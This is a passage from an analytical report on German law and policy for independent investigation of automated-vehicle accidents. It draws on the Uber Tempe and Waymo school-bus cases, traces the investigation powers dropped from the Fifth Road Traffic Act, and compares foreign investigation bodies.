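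The UN came closest to the commission's loop on paper. Its experts' 2021 plans for a new assessment method combined a scenario catalogue with simulation, track tests, road tests, audits and in-service monitoring. The monitoring was partly meant to supply a common database with new scenarios from the road. The drafts of the global regulations adopted in June 2026 kept monitoring and reporting. Reports to an authority help it supervise, but other manufacturers can test against them only if someone converts them into scenarios and shares them.

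Germany's 2021 Act on level 4 vehicles could supply such material. It requires keepers to store data on conflict situations, expressly including near misses. The KBA may collect the data to monitor safe operation and may make non-personal data available for research. The storage duty covers more than the commission's trigger, because it applies even if automated driving has not ended. But the duty falls on the keeper, who may know little about why the car misread a scene, and the Act does not require the KBA to build a catalogue from the data. In April 2026 no level 4 vehicle held an operating permit, so there was also no regular operation from which the KBA could have collected data.

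## Investigating accidents independently

The commission's case for an accident agency begins with a distinction in German criminal law between acting unlawfully and being to blame. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others breaks the law, but a court may find the driver not to blame. The court decides this afterwards, when it knows who was there, what the driver could see and how much time remained. The commission argued in rule 8 that nobody can readily turn such judgements into general instructions for a car, because each depends on the particular situation and on people who behave unpredictably. It therefore wanted an independent public agency to process the lessons from accidents systematically.

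This argument has a gap, because if a court's verdict on one dilemma cannot become a general rule, fifty verdicts will not add up to a program either. But an agency could find out how the car got into the dilemma, and whether driving more slowly or detecting someone earlier would have avoided it. It could also check the simple rules that the commission adopted despite its doubts. Under rule 7, a car must damage property if this prevents injury to people. The BMVI edition concedes that this could go badly wrong if the property is a road tanker full of oil, or if the damage brings down a large city's power grid. The commission kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to prevent the most accidents, but only experience can show how often such exceptions occur.

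### All accidents or only dilemmas

The reasoning in rule 8, read literally, covers only dilemmas. An agency limited to dilemmas would have very little to do, and it could not tell which crashes involved one until someone had investigated them. A crash that looks like a choice between two victims may turn out to be a case of late braking. Section 11.2 of the commission's report also assumes a wider task, since under it the agency receives situations that cars have misinterpreted, whether or not they involved a dilemma. The argument therefore supports investigating accidents in general, and near misses too.

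Hermann Winner and the transport ministry's scientific advisory board also wanted an accident investigation body, though neither was particularly interested in dilemmas.

The commission suggested either a bureau for investigating accidents or an office for safety. The bureau would start work after a crash and recommend changes. The office could also watch trends and perhaps set requirements, so it could act sooner. But if it set requirements, it would have to investigate crashes that those requirements had failed to prevent, and manufacturers would be careful about what they told it. The United States separates the two jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards and can order recalls, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and recommends changes. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the transport department in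 1975. Germany already has the KBA for approvals and recalls but lacks a bureau for investigating accidents.

### From notification to follow-up

An investigation starts when someone reports an accident. The police attend most serious crashes but may not know that software was driving, so manufacturers and operators should also be required to report accidents. Germany already has local accident commissions, which identify places where accidents cluster and decide on remedies, according to the German Road Safety Council (DVR's *Verkehrsunfallaufnahme*, 2025). This works for a dangerous junction, but a software fault might cause one accident in each of twenty towns, and no local commission would see a cluster.

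Investigators then have to secure the data before the car overwrites it. Under rule 16, the vehicle should record who was responsible for driving and when, especially when control passes between human and machine, and countries should standardise these logs. The logs show whether the system was driving, but to find out why it failed, investigators also need the sensor recordings, the software version and the software's classification of each object. The event data recorder that EU law requires in new cars is little help with this because it keeps only about five seconds of speed, braking and similar values before a crash.

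Investigators compare what was on the road with how the software classified it. They can replay the recording with one thing changed, such as the car's speed, to see whether the crash still happens. They also examine decisions made long before the crash, asking who allowed the car onto that road and what the company knew about earlier errors.

Investigators publish their findings and address recommendations to whoever can act on them, which may be the manufacturer, the KBA, the ministry or the owner of the road. They cannot order anyone to act, but in European aviation the recipient of a recommendation must reply within 90 days and explain what it has done or why it will do nothing. If a carmaker responds by retraining its network, the new version needs testing again, and the accident can become a test scenario for other manufacturers.

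### Investigating without assigning blame

Germany has long had independent bodies that investigate accidents in other kinds of transport. The BFU investigates air accidents, the BSU investigates accidents at sea, and the BEU, set up in 2017, investigates rail accidents. All three look for causes in order to prevent future accidents, and leave guilt and liability to the courts.

The separation helps both sides. Engineers who fear prosecution say little, so European aviation law restricts how statements made to investigators can be used for other purposes. Prosecutors need proof against a particular person and can close a case once they find that nobody committed a crime. Civil courts decide who must pay, and neither they nor prosecutors have to find out why a lawful design was dangerous.

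The KBA, by contrast, checks whether a vehicle complies with its approval and whether it needs a recall. When an approved car crashes, the approval itself may have been too lenient, and the KBA is badly placed to judge that. Routine inspections also have limits. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, calls the overall inspection of driverless vehicles every 90 days disproportionate, partly because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. That argument may hold for worn brakes, but a car that misidentifies a pedestrian can still pass its own diagnosis.

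### The Tempe inquiry

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had Uber's automated driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB published preliminary findings after two months and adopted its final report in November 2019. It used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The distances below are approximate and assume a constant speed of 71 km/h.

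| Time before impact | Distance | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | Reclassified it as an unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 51 m | Classified it as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s | 24 m | Recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back its response for one second |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
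| 0 s | 0 m | Hit Herzberg at 63 km/h |

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop from 71 km/h in about 34 metres. The system therefore had much more distance than it needed to stop when it detected Herzberg, and still had enough when it first classified her as a bicycle. But whenever it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings.

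Uber had introduced the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and Arizona's lack of oversight. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing, and that Arizona make them apply for permission to test.

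The criminal case was much narrower. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. This settled her guilt, but other developers could learn far more from the NTSB's timeline.

### Waymo and the school buses

A more recent case involved no crash. In autumn 2025, school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded driverless Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The school district had counted 19 cases by late November, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall for about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further cases. NHTSA was already examining how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

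An agency that waited for injuries would have had no reason to investigate. The first warnings came from the school district, so an investigator should accept reports from outsiders as well as from companies and the police. The cars kept passing buses after the update, which is a good reason for someone other than the manufacturer to check whether a correction works.

### Data without an investigator

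German law provided for data collection before it provided for anyone to use the data in investigations. On 20 May 2021, the parliament passed the level 4 Act (Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021), which added section 1g to the Road Traffic Act. This section requires keepers to store data and allows the KBA to collect them. The duty covers 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, software version, weather and commands sent from outside. It applies in accidents and near misses, and when the remote supervisor intervenes, the car swerves unexpectedly or operation is disrupted.

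An investigator could have learned a good deal about the Tempe car's movements from such data, but camera and lidar recordings are not on the list. Section 1g also applies only to vehicles with an autonomous driving function. For cars that still need a driver, section 63a requires a record of the time and position when control passes between driver and system, when the system prompts the driver to take over and when it develops a fault. This record is close to the log in rule 16.

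The federal road research institute, BASt, was the obvious candidate to investigate accidents. It has been the central office for accident research since 1970, when more than 21,000 people died on German roads (BASt 2022). In 2021 the Bundesregierung (2021) proposed rules for reorganising its research on accident data, which are the background to today's section 63f. But research needs a representative sample of accidents, whereas a safety investigation may need access to a particular car on the night it crashed.

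### How the Fifth Act lost its investigator

The government's 2017 action plan left out accident investigation, but the idea returned in drafts of the Fifth Act amending the Road Traffic Act. The ministry sent a first draft to interested associations on 29 August 2024, and the road safety council (DVR) welcomed it in *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2024). The bill that followed would have added a new part on accident investigation, sections 63g to 63j, to the Road Traffic Act.

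The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, asked for its removal on 11 April 2025. *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesrat, 2025) expressly supports continuous analysis of accident causes, especially for new technology, but objects to the powers in the bill. The police would have had to report certain accidents to BASt without delay and give its investigators immediate access to the scene. The bill gave criminal proceedings priority, but an officer would have had to judge on the spot whether BASt's work endangered those proceedings, perhaps while also rescuing people and clearing the road. The states feared that repeated or clumsy questioning would change what witnesses remembered. They wanted BASt to use health data only with the person's consent.

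Air investigators face these difficulties too. EU law requires member states to arrange in advance how investigators and prosecutors will share access to a crash site and preserve evidence. The Bundesrat asked for the new part to be put on hold, not abandoned, while the federal government worked out clear rules with the states' justice ministries and police.

The bill lapsed because the old parliament's term ended. A new ministry draft in summer 2025 still contained the investigation powers, and the industry objected to them in August. When the Bundesrat commented on the revised bill on 19 December, section 63g covered parking. Under the version that reached parliament in January 2026, local authorities may use cameras to check whether cars have permission to park (Bundesregierung's bill of the same title, 2026).

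BASt did keep automated access to the central vehicle register for its scientific accident research, at a cost of about €30,000 to set up and €5,000 a year to maintain. Richard Damm, the president of the KBA, supported this at a parliamentary hearing on 23 February. He explained in his *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026) that researchers at crash sites had been reading vehicle details off the registration certificate. Retrieving them from the register will save time, but this access gives BASt no right to a car's driving data.

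The Bundestag passed the Act on 26 March 2026 without restoring the powers (Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). In an accompanying resolution, it asked the government to study drunk cycling and to protect emergency crews better, but did not mention an accident investigator. The states consented on 8 May, and the demands they attached concerned only the digital driving licence (Bundesrat's decision on the Act, 2026). The planned sections never became law, so there can be no cases under them.

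The same Act makes it easier to put driverless cars on the road. It accepts EU type approval as a basis for operating them in Germany and lets the KBA exempt test vehicles from more of the ordinary vehicle regulations.

### The industry's objections

The timing suggests that the objections had some effect, but not whether the states' or the industry's counted for more. The car industry association supported the draft's aims, which it summarised as safer roads through better data analysis, more knowledge about the causes of accidents and a legal framework that keeps up with the technology (VDA's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, 2025). Its criticisms of the details largely match those in Bitkom's *5. Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2025).

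Both associations complained that the draft covered accidents with only property damage, down to scratched paint. They have a point about the workload. The German police recorded about 2.5 million road accidents in 2024, and only about 290,000 of them injured anyone. If automated cars had a similar ratio, including damage-only accidents would multiply the number of cases by more than eight. But a software error that causes a minor scratch can later cause a serious injury. A reasonable compromise would be to have companies report every collision briefly, and to investigate fully only when someone is hurt, the damage is serious or the reports show a pattern.

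The second complaint was duplication. The VDA said the KBA already had all the relevant data and could simply pass them on to BASt. This is partly right for driverless vehicles, and the two authorities should share their data. But the draft also covered automated cars with drivers, to which section 1g does not apply. Even for driverless vehicles, the KBA's right to collect the listed data is no substitute for the sensor recordings.

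The draft would also have let BASt use outside helpers. Bitkom warned that companies could not guarantee these helpers immediate access, because they would first have to train them, audit how they protected trade secrets and sign data protection agreements. The VDA likewise wanted only BASt's own specialists to investigate. Using only its own staff would be expensive, since BASt would need people on call throughout the country. BASt's long-running in-depth accident study, GIDAS, relies on university-based teams in Hanover and Dresden. A stronger objection to outside helpers, which neither association raised, is that independent experts on automated driving are scarce and many of them also work for carmakers.

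The most serious dispute was about entering business premises and taking away data carriers. Bitkom argued that this requires at least a judge's order, and that a manufacturer needs the same data to find the fault and meet its own reporting duties. The Federal Constitutional Court has accepted since 1971 that a law may allow officials to inspect business premises during working hours without a judge's order. Searching the premises or seizing a data carrier against the company's will is a greater intrusion, so Bitkom's demand seems justified there, except when the data might disappear. The manufacturer's need for the data is easier to meet, because investigators can copy the data in the company's presence and leave it a copy.

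### BASt and the ministry

Even with the powers in the draft, BASt would have been a doubtful choice. It has great expertise, but like the KBA it is subordinate to the transport ministry, which writes the rules for automated vehicles with BASt's advice. As investigator, BASt might have had to conclude that a rule was too weak, that the KBA had applied it badly or that its own advice had been wrong. BASt also runs GIDAS jointly with the car industry's research association, which is sensible for research but would be awkward for an investigator.

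An agency can be independent even if it belongs to a ministry. The BFU, which investigates air accidents, belongs to the same ministry as BASt, but the law forbids the ministry to instruct its investigators on whether to open an investigation, what to examine or what to write in the report. The commission did not define "independent" in rule 8, but the word probably implies at least this much protection if the agency is to learn from mistakes by public authorities as well as manufacturers. The Fifth Act gives BASt no such protection, so BASt is not independent in this sense. Parliament could create a protected unit within BASt, although a separate bureau would be cleaner. Another option is a single board for all kinds of transport, like the Dutch and Norwegian boards, which also investigate road accidents.

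Britain has gone further in law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. They can enter premises and secure evidence, powers much like those that were dropped from the German draft. Since a minister appoints them, their independence will depend partly on how freely they can criticise the government's authorisation decisions. The British government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.
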